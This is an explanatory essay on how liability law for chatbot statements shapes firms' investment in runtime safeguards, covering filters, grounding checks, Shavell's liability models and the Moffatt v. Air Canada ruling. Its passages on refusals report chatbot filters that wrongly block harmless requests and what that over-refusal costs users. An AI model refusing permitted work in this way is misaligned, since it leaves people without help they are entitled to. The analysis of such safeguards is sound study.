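# How liability for chatbot statements shapes firms' investment in runtime safeguards

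## What runtime safeguards do, and who can be held responsible

Companies use chatbots to answer customers, give advice and keep people company. These chatbots are based on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in their training data. Some of their answers are false, and some do harm. The law on liability for chatbot statements determines who pays for the resulting loss. Courts in the United States and Canada mostly apply older rules on misrepresentation, agency, defamation, negligence and defective products, and the European Union has added its own legislation.

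Firms can act before any loss occurs by using runtime safeguards, which are checks or limits that operate while a chatbot is in use, such as a filter on its answers. Lawyers and economists generally expect the prospect of paying damages to make firms more careful. With chatbots, it is less clear whether that prospect leads them to adopt safeguards that prevent harm or measures that mainly look good in court. The answer depends largely on what the safeguards do, what they cost, and who would have to pay for harm if firms didn't use them.

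### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose a customer asks a phone company's chatbot, "I'm moving abroad in March. Can I cancel without the exit fee?" The company waives the fee only if the customer gives thirty days' notice and sends proof of the move. A plain "yes" would be false and might cost the customer a few hundred dollars.

The message first passes through an input filter, a classifier that labels it as acceptable or not before the main model processes it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants, one on the request and one on the reply. Each filter is itself a language model that receives a description of what the assistant is for and returns a single token (a word or part of a word) meaning allow or block. Nine in ten checks finished within about 60 milliseconds, excluding network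 time. In the team's benchmark, a filter given only a list of forbidden requests caught 87% of overt attacks but only 14.5% of messages that fell outside the assistant's job. A filter given a refined list of permitted requests instead caught 93.5% of those out-of-scope messages. Scope matters for liability because a phone company, for example, gains little from a chatbot that also gives medical advice, but takes on the risk of every wrong answer.

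The system then looks up the company's own documents, here the cancellation terms, and passes the relevant passages to the model along with the question. The price list for AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, a cloud service for running AI models, gives an example in which lookup costs $350 a month for 100,000 questions against 50 gigabytes of documents. In another example, a support chatbot's filters for harmful content and forbidden topics cost $0.90 per 1,000 questions. Together, lookup and filters cost less than half a cent per question, not counting the model itself.

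A firm pays more when it supplies a model with more text. With *GROUND* (2026), a system that answers questions about company data, sending the full set of company definitions with each question used five times as many tokens and took 1.3 times as long as asking the model directly. More text also doesn't guarantee truer answers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) tested models for a live support agent at the company T-Tech. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the entire support knowledge base reduced the share of answers that an automated judge flagged for an unsupported claim or a broken rule only from 17.5% to 17.1%.

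The check that bears most directly on the false "yes" comes after the model has drafted its reply, when the system compares the draft with the retrieved terms. Published results vary widely:

- In the 1,800 test scenarios of *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a check based on similarity between answer and source caught 52% of false statements and had a false-alarm rate of 18%, often because a correct paraphrase did not resemble the source closely enough. A comparison with records of what the system had actually done, which would expose a false "I have cancelled your contract", caught 91% with 4% false alarms.
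- In a four-week pilot of *FinGround* (2026), 24 financial analysts put 1,847 questions about company filings to a system that checks answers claim by claim. Its false-alarm rate was 6.1% and its miss rate 3.8%, though the count of misses includes only those the analysts noticed.
- A fact-checking design in *HalluDetect* (2025), on chatbots for legal questions, needed four model calls per answer instead of two. It cut the share of chats containing false statements from 60% to 50%. A different design got to 47% with three calls.

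These figures come from different tasks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They suggest that checking an answer for truth is harder than filtering out attacks, and that using more computation does not reliably improve accuracy. Checking can also make answers less useful. When Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review its own drafts, the share of flagged answers fell from 17.5% to 15.8%, but the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need also fell, from 86.0% to 82.9%. AWS charges for its version of the check by the combined length of the source, question and answer, so checking an answer against long contract terms costs more than checking it against short ones.

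Delay is a weak reason to leave out the simpler checks. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), the input filter took 20.5 milliseconds, a scan of the retrieved documents 11.5 and an output check 29.2, while the model typically took 300 to 2,000 milliseconds. A guard that writes out its reasoning is slower. *StepGuard* (2026) used one that took about 600 milliseconds per check and ran about four times per task, for a total of 7% of task time. *Tool Receipts* also tested asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers, which took three to five seconds, longer than most customers will wait for each reply.

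### Refusals, warnings and people

If a check fails, the system can refuse to answer. This risks over-refusal, the refusal of harmless or useful requests. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's filters wrongly block fewer than 1% of legitimate messages in production. That rate depended on paying for a more capable filter than the smallest model they tried, which was the fastest but let through only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Better engineering can reduce both over-refusal and computing costs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the company's filters against requests for help with weapons added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to refusals of harmless queries. The newer version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. It achieves this by screening all traffic with a very cheap test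 and sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one.

The business a firm loses through refusals is harder to measure, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addressed this by comparing nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the thirteen sets of conversations that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The conversations come from research sites and mostly from older models, and Kireyev warns against applying the magnitudes to consumer products. A phone company's customer who wants to cancel a contract will probably call after a refusal rather than give up, and the company then pays for the staff time.

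If the customer writes that they cannot go on living, a crisis safeguard detects the signs of distress, shows a helpline number, and may alert someone else. Another safeguard estimates in the background whether the user is probably a minor and changes what the chatbot will do accordingly. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported in August that OpenAI was moving every user it detects as under 18 into a version of ChatGPT without romantic language or implied feelings. Showing a helpline number costs almost nothing. The main drawback is detection errors, because adults mistaken for children lose features and children mistaken for adults lose the protection.

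Handing conversations over to a person is the safeguard with the largest wage bill. In a randomised test with about 17,700 conversations handled by T-Tech's new agent, Stoianov and colleagues found that the share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% under the old scripted bot to 80.8%, and operator time per customer fell by 30%. These savings give a deployer a commercial reason to hand over less often, even if the customer's problem remains, and the researchers note that a closed conversation is not necessarily a solved one. How often a chatbot offers a person is also a poor guide to how often customers reach one. In a live trial in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the share of replies offering to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while the actual hand-over rate stayed near 8%.

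The last safeguards are logging and review. For each message, Uber's system records the filter's decision, the policy version in force and the delay. It keeps only redacted or shortened samples of the content, for a limited time. Developers or security analysts review the misclassified messages, and a human reviewer must approve every policy change before it takes effect. The reviewers' time costs more than the storage. Review comes too late to help the customer who received the false "yes", but it can stop later customers from getting the same answer.

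### Training and disclaimers

Training changes a model's tendencies before anyone uses it, and it can do more than a runtime check. When T-Tech trained an open model on support conversations, the share of its answers that were flagged fell from 68.6% to 8.6%, a far larger drop than when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts. The trained model also addressed the customer's need less often, in 71.5% of cases against 89.0%. But if a company changed its cancellation terms this morning, only a lookup and a check against the current terms can account for the change. Training and runtime safeguards are also often controlled by different companies, since many companies rent a model they cannot retrain and control only the system around it.

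A disclaimer is a notice that a chatbot's answers may be wrong or should not be relied on. It does not correct a false answer, but it may lead the reader to double-check, and it may later lead a court to find that trusting the answer was less reasonable.

### Who pays and who loses

The developer builds the underlying model. The deployer, here the phone company, puts the chatbot in front of users. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The user usually bears the loss first, in this case the exit fee. A third party can suffer a loss without using the chatbot, for instance a person it falsely describes as a criminal. An insurer may pay in place of the developer or deployer, and can set conditions in return.

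*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes how US law might divide liability among these parties. If a court treats the chatbot as a product, a person it harms can sue anyone in the supply chain, including the developer. If the court treats it as a service, liability usually depends on whether the provider took reasonable care. Software has features of both, so which category applies is open to argument. A company can also be liable for failing to supervise those who act for it, or vicariously liable for their wrongs even when it was not itself at fault.

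One argument for placing the loss on the firms is that users can rarely detect a defect in a system and could not fix it if they did. But Gabison and Xian point out that providers cannot foresee every way customers will use their systems, and so resist taking on a risk they cannot quantify. This objection is stronger for a developer, whose model may serve thousands of deployers, than for a phone company that wrote the cancellation terms and chose to let a chatbot explain them.

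### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The customer would have to show that the phone company owed them care, that it fell below the standard of care (the level of precaution a court treats as reasonable in the circumstances), and that this caused the loss. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. In a product case, the claimant must still prove that a defect caused the harm, but the maker cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful. The distinction is less clear for design defects, which are design flaws that make a product unreasonably dangerous. Some US courts ask whether the maker could have used a safer design, which comes close to asking whether it was careful. A good safeguard can help a firm in a negligence case even when harm occurs, because it is evidence of care, but under pure strict liability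 it helps only by preventing the harm.

Damages are the money a court orders the losing side to pay, normally to compensate the claimant and in some US cases also to punish. The likelihood and size of damages determine how much a firm gains by taking care. Many disputes end instead in a settlement, in which the firm pays an agreed sum, usually without admitting fault and often on confidential terms. A settlement therefore reveals little about what a court would have decided.

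In the United States, a firm often responds to a lawsuit with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early. Before anyone has tested the evidence, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would give a remedy if they were. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues, and the firm may still win by showing that the chatbot never gave the alleged answer or that the answer caused no loss. If the judge grants the motion, the claim fails on the facts as alleged, but this does not establish that the chatbot was safe. Much of the American law on chatbots so far consists of rulings at this stage.

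### Protective and defensible measures

A protective measure lowers the rate or severity of harm to users or others, while a defensible measure improves the firm's position in court, whether or not it lowers harm. Many measures do both. If the phone company checks each draft against its cancellation terms, fewer customers hear a false "yes", and the company can show a judge that it took care. A disclaimer under the chat window may help the company in court while customers still pay exit fees they did not expect. Conversely, a company that quietly sends every question about fees to its staff may prevent a good deal of loss but have little written evidence of it.

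Whether a measure is protective or defensible depends on how the firm actually runs it, so a description of the measure is not enough to classify it. OpenAI, for example, promised to alert parents of teenagers in serious danger, but no alerts arrived when testers posing as teenagers wrote about self-harm for up to an hour (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). General commitments are even weaker evidence. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none identified who in the company was accountable for responsible AI. A firm needs a count of harm with and without a measure to show that it protects users, while a policy document and a log may be enough to show that it is defensible.

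## How expected damages become a safeguard budget

A firm that judges a safeguard purely on cost will buy it if it costs less than the damages it avoids. Courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether a firm was careful enough, and economists use one to work out how much care would be best for society. The firm counts only the losses it expects to pay for, whereas the comparison for society includes every loss the safeguard prevents.

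### The Hand formula

The best-known legal version comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in New York after two men working with a tug had adjusted its lines carelessly. The barge drifted into a tanker, was holed by the tanker's propeller, and sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous evening and nobody noticed the leak. The owner sued for the loss, and the federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner had also been careless.

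In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. The court concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the barge's sinking.

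Hand put no figures into his formula and weighed the burden in everyday terms, remarking that a barge must not become its attendant's prison. For a chatbot, the burden includes computing costs, delay, refusals of harmless questions and the wages of staff who take over conversations. Few safeguards remove a danger completely, so it makes sense to compare a safeguard's burden with the harm it would prevent, rather than with all the harm the chatbot might do.

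### What society and the firm each minimise

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory that turns this comparison into a prediction about behaviour. In the basic model, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, a firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident that causes a loss L. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimises

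x + p(x)L,

the cost of care plus the expected loss. At that point, which economists label x*, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Spending less leaves cheap precautions unused, and spending more costs more than it saves.

The firm has a different sum to minimise:

x + q · p(x) · D.

Here q is the chance that an injured person claims and wins, and D is what the firm then pays, including the cost of handling the claim. The firm's expected liability is q · p(x) · D. If q · D equals L, the firm's interest matches society's and it spends x*. The firm spends too little if q · D is smaller than L and too much if it is larger. A legal rule can therefore change a safeguard budget by changing how often victims win compensation or how much they receive.

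The simplest version of the model assumes that firms care only about average costs, that lawsuits are free and that victims can do nothing to avoid harm. The last assumption fits chatbots poorly, since a customer can often look up the terms. Shavell shows that courts can still give firms and victims the right incentives by refusing compensation to careless victims, provided the courts set the right standard of care for each.

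### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, if every victim recovers the full loss, the firm faces the same sum as society and chooses x*. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of care at x*, a firm that spends x* owes nothing, while one that spends slightly less is liable for every accident. This jump in liability gives the firm a strong reason to meet the standard and no reason to spend more.

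In theory, both rules thus lead firms to take the same care, but negligence requires more of courts. Under strict liability, a court has to measure only the harm. Under negligence, it also has to determine how much care was worthwhile and how much the firm took, so precautions that the court cannot observe do not help the firm's defense.

The rules also differ in who bears the remaining losses and in how much the firm uses the chatbot. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first showed that injurers who meet the negligence standard engage in a risky activity too much, because they don't pay for the harm that careful conduct still causes. A phone company that runs the required check could send twice as many questions to its chatbot. Its customers would then bear roughly twice as many of the remaining errors, and the company would owe no damages.

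### An uncertain standard of care

No court has a settled list of the checks a chatbot needs, so a firm has to guess what a judge will accept. Suppose a firm already runs one check, which leaves customers with $60,000 of losses a year. A second check would cost $25,000 and prevent $20,000 of those losses, so society is better off without it. But the firm believes there is a 60% chance that a court would find one check inadequate, and a 5% chance that it would find two inadequate. If every customer who loses money files a claim, the second check cuts the firm's expected liability from $36,000 to $2,000. The firm buys the check because this $34,000 saving is more than the $25,000 cost.

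Firms overspend in this way only when courts are slightly unpredictable. In Shavell's analysis, firms take too much care when judges' errors cluster closely around the truth, because a little extra care then makes a finding of negligence much less likely. If the second check lowered the probability of that finding only from 60% to 55%, it would save the firm only $14,000, so the firm would not buy it.

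Courts can also set a standard that is predictable but wrong. If it is too low, firms meet it and spend no more. If it is a little too high, they still meet it, because that costs less than being liable. If it is far too high, they ignore it, accept liability and spend x*.

### A million conversations

An invented example shows the effect of unclaimed losses. A phone company's chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a year and misstates company policy in 0.5% of them. One misstatement in ten costs the customer $600. For $100,000 a year, the company can buy a safeguard that removes 80% of the misstatements. Of the customers who lose money, 2% file a claim, and each claim costs the company $1,100, including the $600 loss and $500 for handling.

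| Per year | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatements | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Customers who lose $600 | 500 | 100 |
| Total customer losses | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Claims | 10 | 2 |
| Company's cost of claims | $11,000 | $2,200 |
| Cost of the check | $0 | $100,000 |

The check would save customers $240,000, well over twice its price, so under the Hand formula a company without it is negligent. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $8,800. A manager who looked only at that figure would reject the check, even though the law clearly favours the customers and every claimant wins.

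The check prevents 400 losses, so it would save the company $440,000 if everyone who suffered a loss made a claim. Under strict liability, it pays for itself only if at least about 23% of them claim. Under negligence, the threshold is about 18%, because a company that has bought the check owes nothing for the 100 losses that remain. Both thresholds are far above 2%.

The price of the check matters as much as the claim rate. The $100,000 check costs ten cents a conversation, which could pay for extra model calls and some staff review. An equally effective check at half a cent a conversation, roughly what AWS charges for document lookup and filters on one question, would cost $5,000 a year. It would pay for itself once just over 1% of customers who lost money made a claim. Even weak liability can therefore lead a firm to buy cheap automated checks, but safeguards that rely on staff time need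 a much stronger threat of liability.

A company may also buy the check to keep its customers. In Shavell's model, buyers who can see how risky each firm's product is will pay less for the riskier ones, and firms then take the right amount of care without any liability. If buyers know only the average risk across all firms, a firm that takes more care cannot charge more for it, and without liability no firm takes any. Someone choosing a phone contract has no practical way to compare chatbots' error rates, so the phone company is closer to the second situation. Someone a chatbot defames may not be a customer, and so may have no purchase to withhold.

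### Why losses go unclaimed, and what larger damages would do

A victim who thinks only of money sues when the harm exceeds the cost of suing. A customer who has lost $600 has little reason to hire a lawyer, even if the threat of lawsuits would prevent hundreds of similar losses. In an extreme example from Shavell, a $1 precaution would cut the chance of a $100 loss from certainty to 1%, but suing costs the victim $200. Nobody sues, so the injurer takes no care and society loses $100. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the total expected cost, including the rare lawsuit, would be $4.

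There can be too many lawsuits, because victims ignore the costs that their suits impose on others. Shavell cites estimates that the administrative costs of the American liability system are a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. When he was writing, about half of US tort litigation concerned car accidents, and he suggests that much of it may do little for safety, since drivers already fear injury and prosecution.

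Courts could instead raise the damages in the cases that do reach them. If injurers pay for only a fraction q of the harm they cause, multiplying damages by 1/q restores the right incentive. With a claim rate of 2%, the phone company would have to pay $30,000 for each $600 loss. Ten such claims would cost it $300,000, the same as its customers' total losses, and the check would be well worth buying. But a court would need to know the claim rate. If it guessed 2% and the true figure was 10%, the company would pay five times the harm it caused. Courts also usually reserve damages above the actual loss for conduct far outside what is acceptable, and an ordinary wrong answer about an exit fee would rarely qualify.

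### A rare injury and a firm that cannot pay

A serious injury or death gives a family much more reason to sue than a $600 loss gives a customer, but the firm may not have enough money to pay the damages.

Suppose a chatbot sold as a companion has a 2% chance each year of contributing to an injury for which a court would award $10 million. A crisis safeguard that costs $60,000 a year would reduce that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $200,000 to $50,000 a year, a reduction worth two and a half times the safeguard's price. Assume that the victim always sues, and wins whenever the liability rule allows it.

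| What the firm can pay | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Buys the $60,000 safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | $150,000 | $200,000 | Under either rule |
| $3.5 million | $52,500 | $70,000 | Only under negligence |
| $1 million | $15,000 | $20,000 | Under neither rule |

The firm that can pay in full buys the safeguard, but the firm with $1 million does not, because it loses $1 million whether the award is $1 million or $10 million. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 in assets, who treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Such firms take too little care and are too willing to enter risky businesses.

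Negligence gives the middle firm a stronger incentive to buy the safeguard than strict liability does. Under negligence, buying it meets the standard and frees the firm from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. In the example, a firm needs $4 million in assets before it will buy the safeguard under strict liability, but only $3 million under negligence. This matches Shavell's general result that under negligence firms start taking proper care at a level of assets below the harm they might cause.

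That result assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds the opposite ranking when care costs money, as safeguards do. Victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on care, so a firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it doesn't bear the whole cost of its precautions. This effect is small when accidents are rare, and including it in the example does not change which firms buy the safeguard.

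Researchers long treated firms that escape lawsuits and firms that cannot pay damages as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. Multiplying damages would persuade the phone company to buy its check, but it would not affect a companion-chatbot firm with $1 million, which already cannot pay the existing award. A firm may even choose to have few assets, for instance by putting a risky chatbot in a separate subsidiary. Insurance can cover what the firm cannot pay, but a firm with few assets to protect has little reason to buy it.

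Direct safety rules avoid both difficulties, because a regulator can act before anyone is hurt and does not need a victim to sue. Shavell concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

### When the developer and the deployer are different firms

The examples so far involve a single firm. When a deployer rents its model from a developer, both firms can make the chatbot safer. Two recent papers use game theory to study how the firms divide this work. Their results follow from assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining, and neither paper contains data on what any company spends on safety.

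Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one developer that supplies several competing deployers. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms act in a fixed order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, which benefits every deployer.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
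3. Each deployer decides how much to add for its own chatbot.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Accidents cost the deployers money through fines or lost reputation. These costs fall as investment rises, but each additional investment reduces them by less. The developer pays nothing for accidents directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. In the paper, investment mostly means collecting data and training on it, so the results apply to runtime safeguards only by analogy. A check against a deployer's own documents resembles the investment in step 3 because it helps only that deployer.

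Each deployer in this model has a target level of safety and adds only what the developer has not already provided. Competition raises that target. A safer chatbot lowers a travel agency's costs, which helps it win customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

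But industry profit is a poor guide to how much safety customers need. Suppose three deployers have moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the investment halves the avoidable accident costs. For a given investment by the developer, Tsoy's formulas then put the deployers' target about 29% above the level that maximises industry profit, but about 9% below the level that maximises the sum of profit and consumers' benefits. Even this broader measure leaves out harm to consumers that firms don't pay for, such as the unclaimed $600 losses.

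Competition can also reduce safety. As the number of deployers grows, each one earns less from making its chatbot safer, so it aims for a lower level of safety. The developer, however, has a reason to invest more in safety, because its investment serves more customers.

The developer may nevertheless invest too little, because it receives only part of the value it creates. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it captures half of what its investment is worth to the deployers. Suppose also that its general safety data transfers only partly to each deployer's task, with an exponent of 0.5 in the model. Then, while the deployers are adding safety of their own, the developer invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The deployers would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay.

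Tsoy also considers making the developer liable. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, investment and profits stay the same because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost, much as firms shift losses between themselves through indemnities. If the law adds new liability, the firms have more reason to invest but earn less from the chatbot, and the overall effect depends on how far investment can reduce the new costs. But no firm in the model runs out of money. If the deployer in the earlier example could pay only $1 million, moving liability to a wealthier developer could change how much the firms invest.

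### Minimum-safety rules

In Tsoy's model, a minimum-safety rule never reduces safety. A rule for deployers has no effect if they already meet it. Otherwise, they raise their investment to meet it, and the developer invests at least as much as before. A rule for the developer may lead deployers to add less, but total safety does not fall. Very strict rules can make the chatbot unprofitable, so deployers may stop using it or the developer may leave the market. These results assume perfect enforcement and exclude catastrophic risks.

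*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a model to show that a weak safety rule can make a product less safe. In the simplest case, one developer and one deployer share revenue that rises in proportion to the product's safety, and each pays a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds. Without any rule, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.50. A rule that requires only the deployer to ensure a level of 0.49 lowers the total to 0.49. The developer's share of revenue rises from 50% to about 88%, and the deployer's profit falls to zero.

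The rule backfires because the developer knows that the deployer must meet the minimum anyway, so it can cut its own spending and leave the deployer to make up the difference. If the two firms keep an equal split of revenue, the paper's formulas imply a much larger drop in safety. With a minimum of 0.38, the developer does best by contributing nothing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, some weak rule aimed only at the deployer will backfire whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue.

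Rules for both firms can have the opposite effect. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the finished product, safety doubles to 1.0 and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each firm wanted to invest more if the other did too, but without the rules neither could rely on the other's promise.

A standard of care that courts apply only to deployers could work like the weak rule if deployers pay enough for falling short of it. Whether it would backfire depends largely on how deployers respond to a less safe model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, so any cut by the developer makes the product less safe. In Tsoy's, the deployer makes up for such cuts until the product reaches the deployer's own safety target. Laufer and colleagues' developer also invests after agreeing its share of revenue,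 so it can spend less on safety without losing any of that share, while Tsoy's invests first and can charge more for a safer model. A phone company that keeps adding checks until its chatbot's error rate is acceptable behaves like Tsoy's deployer, while one that installs the same filters on whatever model it rents is closer to Laufer and colleagues'.

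## False statements to customers: misrepresentation and agency

If the phone company's customer acts on the false "yes", cancels, and has to pay the exit fee, the natural claim is negligent misrepresentation, which covers a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. The customer must also show that the statement counts as the company's own (attribution). Very few published decisions apply these rules to a company's own chatbot. The best known comes from a Canadian small-claims tribunal and concerns a claim for C$880.

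### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket to Toronto, then another for the flight home, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel.

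In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided the dispute on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Moffatt did not use the words "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers treated the complaint about relying on the chatbot as that claim and went through the five things a claimant must prove.

He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service and Moffatt was its customer. There was little dispute that the chatbot's answer was false, since an Air Canada representative had already admitted by email that it contained "misleading words" and had promised to look into updating it.

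Air Canada failed to meet the standard of care largely because it offered no evidence. It had to take reasonable steps to keep its statements to customers accurate, but it told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested the answers. Rivers was left with a chatbot and a web page that contradicted each other, and concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care. It is therefore unclear from the case how much checking would have been enough. The chatbot may not even have been a language model, since the chat took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

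The airline's main argument, about reliance, was that Moffatt could have found the correct policy with one click, because the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to it. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The answer also looked complete, with a deadline and a link to the refund form, and nothing in it suggested that the page would contradict it. The airline would have had a much better argument if the chatbot had left the timing open and referred the reader to the page for it. There is also an economic case for the ruling, because Air Canada could correct the error once, whereas every customer would have had to check separately.

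Rivers then had to assess Moffatt's loss. Moffatt had asked about the reduced fares beforehand and pursued the refund for months afterwards, so Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. An airline employee had quoted about $380 each way by telephone. Air Canada offered no other figure, and Rivers assumed that its evidence would not have helped it. Rivers therefore used the $380 and added taxes and charges.

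| Canadian dollars | Moffatt paid | Reduced fare, as Rivers calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | 794.98 | 474.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver | 845.38 | 505.25 |
| Total in the decision | 1,630.36 | 979.48 |

The tribunal set damages at $650.88, the difference between the totals. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The decision contains two addition errors of ten dollars each, both of which lowered Moffatt's award. The tickets cost $1,640.36 together, and the parts of the reduced outward fare add up to $464.23, so the damages should have been $670.88.

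### How far the decision reaches

The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to Mondaq's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt could enforce the order through a court, but the tribunal's reasoning does not bind any court. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is "not a court decision." The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it a milestone, but legally only an incremental step from older rulings on pre-programmed tools.

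Judges and lawyers cite it anyway, partly because they have nothing better to cite. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reported in June that no similar American case appeared to have been decided. American lawsuits about chatbots mostly concern defamation or harm to mental health, rather than wrong answers about a company's own terms. This is probably due in part to the cost of suing, which can exceed the value of a small claim.

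### Whose statement is it?

A company can speak only through people and things, so the law needs rules about which statements count as its own. For employees, those rules come from agency law, under which an agent acts for a principal. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has expressly or implicitly permitted. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. For example, a shop that puts an assistant at the till may have to honour a discount the assistant gives, even if the manager had privately forbidden it.

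Actual authority fits the phone company's case poorly, because the company wanted its chatbot to explain the exit fee and never gave it permission to waive the fee. Apparent authority fits better, because the company put the chat window on its own site, under its own name, and invited questions. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies apparent authority to customer-service chatbots in this way, and argues that a business whose chatbot speaks for it should take responsibility for the answers.

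Strictly speaking, though, an agent has to be a person. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the phone company is responsible for its chatbot's answer as it would be for a misprinted price list. The choice of theory can change the effect of a clear notice that the chatbot cannot agree to discounts. If the chatbot is like an agent, the notice limits what customers may reasonably believe about its authority. If it is a tool, the company cannot argue that the chatbot exceeded its authority, and the notice matters only to whether the customer should have relied on the answer.

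American statutes also use the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines it as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Such a program can form a contract for its user, but it has no legal standing of its own.

This is why a firm cannot successfully argue that its chatbot is responsible for what it says. Rivers supplied the wording of this argument, for which Air Canada is famous. The airline argued, without giving reasons, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, called the submission remarkable, and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. Even separate status would not have helped the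 airline much, since its employees are separate legal persons and it is still liable for what they tell customers at work. A chatbot also owns nothing, so if it alone were liable, the customer could not collect from anyone.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that the law treats AI systems as objects rather than legal persons everywhere it has ruled on their status, and that it normally traces harm caused by an object to a person or company. They think this approach may handle today's liability cases, but expect more autonomous and less predictable future systems to strain it.

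### The German clinic

A German court has examined attribution more thoroughly than Rivers did. Aesthetify sells cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors are two media personalities known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the company's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Both men are doctors, but neither has that specialist qualification.

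A consumer association sued under unfair-competition law. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. The association did not have to show that any customer had relied on the answer or lost money, and no customer received damages.

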